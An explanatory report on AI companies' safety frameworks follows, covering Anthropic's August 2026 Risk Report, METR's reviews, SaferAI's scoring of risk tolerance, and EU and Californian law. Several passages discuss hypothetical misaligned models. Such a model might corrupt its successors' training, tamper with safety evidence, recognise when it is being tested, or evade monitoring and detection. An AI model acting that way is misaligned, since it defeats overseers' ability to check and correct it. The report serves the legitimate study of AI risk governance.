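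At the same time, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. These delays show that Anthropic can sometimes slow down without waiting for its rivals. But Anthropic chose them itself, so critics can learn little from them about what it would do if a pause threatened its lead.

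The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the company's approach promising if the problem mainly requires careful, well-run work by people who care about the outcome. If it requires much more than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

### What "low" meant in the August 2026 Risk Report

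Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows most clearly how the new policy works in practice. It covers models up to 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its February report. A misaligned model used widely inside an AI company could, for example, corrupt the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

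Anthropic bases this rating on eight claims, several of which concern the models. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. It judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It also thinks staff are very unlikely to have missed a severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations would be harder to find, but Anthropic judges the expected harm from this to be low as well.

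The other claims concern what would happen if some of those judgements were wrong. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment or by misalignment confined to particular situations. They include automated monitoring of internal use, human or automated review of code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). Anthropic thinks these safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop a model whose hidden misalignment affected everything it did. It also claims that it has considered enough routes to catastrophe, and that the risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model is low.

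Anthropic bases its claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely on four lines of evidence. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models and, separately, given its alignment tests. Its experiments with deliberately harmful training and its review of how it actually trained these models each support only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring findings can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Models that recognised when they were being tested could undermine both the current tests and the good record of earlier models. Anthropic lists such awareness among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly in larger models.

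The report also showed how an earlier rating could rest on a mistaken belief about safeguards. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block dangerous requests. It retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

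METR, which had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, reviewed the misalignment finding in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

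These conclusions are compatible, because a misaligned model poses little danger if it is not capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a developer may at first rely heavily on the argument that a model's abilities are limited, while the risk is "merely plausible", and add evidence about monitoring and the model's tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But that argument weakens with each more capable model, and METR found the rest of the case too weak to replace it. The rating was also about two months old when the review appeared on 20 October, and it described Anthropic's models as of mid-July.

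Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. More access might not have settled the matter. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly test.

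METR got more access for its work on automated AI research and published the results on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check only some of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

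## Do the frameworks say how much risk is too much?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have not published limits on the probability of catastrophe. METR could say whether it agreed that Anthropic's risk was low, but it had no such limit to compare that rating with. SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has documented the lack of published limits in the most detail.

### How SaferAI scores the frameworks

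In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company scores 0 percent on a criterion if its framework never mentions it and 100 percent if the company meets it in an exemplary way. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

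They graded only the text of each framework, so a company got no credit for undisclosed good practices and lost no marks for breaking its promises.

Risk tolerance makes up 35 percent of the analysis and evaluation mark, or just under 9 percent of the total. Companies earn four-fifths of the risk tolerance mark for defining a tolerance, with equal shares for describing the limit in words, attaching a probability to a described scenario, and setting a fully numerical limit that combines probability with severity. They earn the remaining fifth for consulting the public or regulators about the limit and for justifying why they accept more risk than other industries do.

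| Company | Framework scored | Overall score | Risk tolerance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | 7% |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | First framework, 2025 | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | 4% |

Meta scored highest on risk tolerance because it listed the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. OpenAI got some credit for saying how many deaths or dollars count as severe harm. Google referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part, and it declined to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because its thresholds for them were still exploratory. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for attaching a probability to a scenario, and all scored zero for setting a fully numerical limit.

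The scores are low partly because of the marking scheme. A company that described its limit perfectly in words, but gave no probability and did not explain how it chose the limit, would score about 27 percent, which is close to Meta's 22 percent. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how clearly each company describes the harm, so it is poor evidence of which company would accept less risk.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent overall but only 23 percent on risk tolerance. They suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting practices that already exist, but that some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

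SaferAI is not fully independent, because several of its staff helped write the proposal from which it took its criteria, and it contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. This matters little for the finding that no probability appears, which readers can check themselves, but more for criteria that require judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet published in July, uses nearly the same criteria and gives OpenAI 34 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. SaferAI's later paper gives it 28 percent, though OpenAI had not revised its framework in between.

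The two sets of scores differ much more for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its score for risk tolerance was 57 percent in July, including 75 percent for combining scenarios with probabilities, but 13 percent in SaferAI's paper. xAI had replaced its draft framework in August. The criteria had also become stricter, requiring a tolerance for all risks instead of most. Either change could explain some of the drop.

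### What the newer frameworks change

All four companies have published new texts since SaferAI scored their frameworks, but none of the new texts sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so the main finding still holds.

Some of the other criticisms are now out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that no company gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), but Meta now publishes example pass marks for refusals. Stelling and colleagues also criticised Google for having only one capability threshold for most dangers, but Google has since added a lower one. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision is an improvement overall but still relies on Google's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

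Anthropic would probably score lower now on at least one criterion, its policy of pausing when safeguards fell short. It scored 50 percent on that criterion and has since made the promise much narrower. But Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which they say other companies have not always done. Google's 2025 revision, for example, replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates.

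### SaferAI's proposed remedy

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's alternative, combines current AI safety practice with methods from older industries. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a company first sets a risk tolerance, such as a less than 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. For harms that are hard to count, the company could instead set a maximum probability for a scenario described in words.

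The company then builds a risk model, which sets out how an AI's abilities could lead to the harm, in steps that staff can measure. The best example SaferAI found is xAI's published five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon.

Staff use the risk model to choose "key risk indicators", which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk. Most are scores on capability tests, but they can also measure events outside the company, such as how often criminals use AI successfully in cyberattacks. Each threshold on a risk indicator has a matching "key control indicator", which specifies how well the safeguards must perform once a model reaches that threshold. These safeguards include security against theft, measures against misuse, and evidence that a capable model will not cause harm of its own accord.

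The tolerance determines how demanding each pair must be. If *R* is the inherent risk at a given test score and *T* is the tolerance, the safeguards must remove at least this share of the risk:

1 − *T*/*R*

Suppose, using made-up figures, that the tolerance is 1 in 100,000 per year. Under the risk model, the inherent risk is 2 in 100,000 for an AI model that scores 40 percent on a test of laboratory skills, and 20 in 100,000 for one that scores 60 percent. Safeguards would have to remove half the risk from the weaker model and 95 percent from the stronger one. If the company aimed for half the tolerance to leave a safety margin, the requirements would rise to 75 and 97.5 percent. Staff would then have to convert those percentages into testable requirements, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate.

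Finally, the company explains in advance why each pair should keep the residual risk below the tolerance, and how confident it is. It keeps checking the safeguards after release, since attackers may find new methods even if the model stays the same. If it cannot meet a control threshold, it pauses development or deployment until it can.

An advantage of this method is that a company cannot quietly weaken its standards. Suppose the company in the example decided that removing 90 percent of the stronger model's risk was enough. Ignoring the safety margin, it would have to double its tolerance or argue that the inherent risk was half as large as it had thought, and outsiders could challenge either step. By contrast, a company that promises an "acceptable" level of risk can require less of its safeguards without changing the wording of its promise.

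The four companies have capability thresholds and safeguard requirements, but they don't use a stated risk tolerance to connect the two. Google scored lowest of the four on tolerance but highest of all twelve companies on linking its safeguards to its threats. It scored 50 percent on this link because it explains why some capabilities call for stronger security. OpenAI and Meta scored 25 percent, and Anthropic scored 10 percent.

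### Where other reviewers disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their wider conduct as well as their frameworks. For safety frameworks alone, it gives Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, later than SaferAI's. It concludes that the updated frameworks have "weak teeth" because they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", truly independent audits and clear decision authority.

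"Sometimes" is milder than SaferAI's verdict but doesn't contradict it, because a quantitative threshold can be any numerical cut-off, including a score on a capability test or a refusal rate. OpenAI and Meta have published some cut-offs of this kind, but no maximum probability of harm.

Reviewers disagree more about which companies are doing well. SaferAI put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because other reviewers also count safety research and reports on individual models.

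In SaferAI's October 2024 round, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor, but by July 2025 Meta had overtaken it. Semafor treated this as progress by Meta, though SaferAI had also changed what it rated. The 2024 round covered all of the companies' public documents, while the later one covered only their frameworks, which would tend to hurt a company that publishes a lot of research.

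Stein-Perlman also disagrees with SaferAI about OpenAI's safeguards. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he writes that the new text explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But he objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't give a "level of assurance" (how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work), and he concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". SaferAI gave OpenAI 75 percent, the highest mark of any company, for its verbal standards for safeguards against misuse, because OpenAI named what safeguards should achieve, such as resisting jailbreaks and detecting harmful use. It gave OpenAI only 10 percent for numerical standards, which would specify how reliably safeguards must achieve those goals. Stein-Perlman wanted to know that reliability, which matters more for judging residual risk.

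### The case against a numerical limit

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well enough to compare them with a limit. Suppose an analyst multiplies five uncertain factors, such as the number of would-be attackers and the share who could do the laboratory work, and gets a risk of 1 in 100,000. If the true value of each factor could be half or twice the analyst's best guess, the true risk could be as low as 1 in 3.2 million or as high as 1 in 3,125. The five guesses are unlikely to be all too high or all too low, but a company eager to release a model could easily choose assumptions that bring its estimate under the limit.

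In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept much of this objection but still favour setting a limit. They consider risk thresholds, their term for risk tolerances, more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, use it to help choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use the risk threshold more directly in those decisions.

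This is less ambitious than SaferAI's remedy, which is for a company to show with stated confidence that each pair of thresholds keeps the risk below its limit. It is also easier to adopt now, because a company can decide how much risk it is willing to impose without any data on past catastrophes. It does need data to tell whether a model meets the limit, but it already has that problem when it calls a risk acceptable.

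A number can also mislead. A figure of 1 in 100,000 looks like a measurement even if it began as a guess, and people may repeat it without its assumptions. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a range and requiring the upper end to fall below the limit. That would be strict, since in the example with five factors the central estimate would have to be 32 times lower than the limit.

Verbal ratings can also mislead. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons but still rated the risk no higher than "low". Readers could not tell from that rating whether the estimate had risen by 10% or tenfold.

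Critics can also question a company's right to decide how many deaths the public should risk, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators are ultimately the most appropriate people to set it, and the Frontier Model Forum has called for public debate about the trade-offs. Companies have so far done little to invite that debate. Eleven of the twelve that SaferAI assessed scored zero for seeking outside guidance on their risk tolerance, and Google, the twelfth, scored 10 percent for drawing on research and industry forums.

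A company accepts some risk on the public's behalf whenever it releases a dangerous model, whether or not it states how much. If it published a provisional limit and the reasons for it, the public would at least have something specific to dispute.

Together, these objections are a strong reason not to release a model just because its calculated risk is below a limit, but a weaker reason not to publish the limit. A rough number used alongside capability tests would still show whether two companies mean the same thing by "acceptable", and whether either has changed how much risk it accepts.

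### What European and Californian law require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer than California's law to requiring a statement of acceptable risk. It is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Signatories must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, or use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also explain how they use the tiers or other criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that approach, and leave a safety margin. If a risk is not acceptable, they must reduce it before going ahead.

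The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely". It does not require them to set a maximum probability. They can choose whether to include risk estimates in their tiers.

The tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework all describe what a model can do rather than how likely harm is. There are three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, for example, it can do sustained work about as well as a human expert and reliably evade detection. The loss-of-control tiers are still mostly exploratory, and OpenAI has not settled on a full set for harmful manipulation.

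Each signatory proposes its own criteria, but the Commission can challenge them. Under the AI Act's timetable, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that does not sign the Code, as Meta declined to do in 2025, must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

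California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does not say how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. It is mainly a disclosure law, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deployment. Each developer chooses its own thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it puts no number on "material".

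Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. Publishing a numerical limit would make violations easier to identify and the company easier to sue, so companies have a financial reason to keep their standards for acceptable risk vague.
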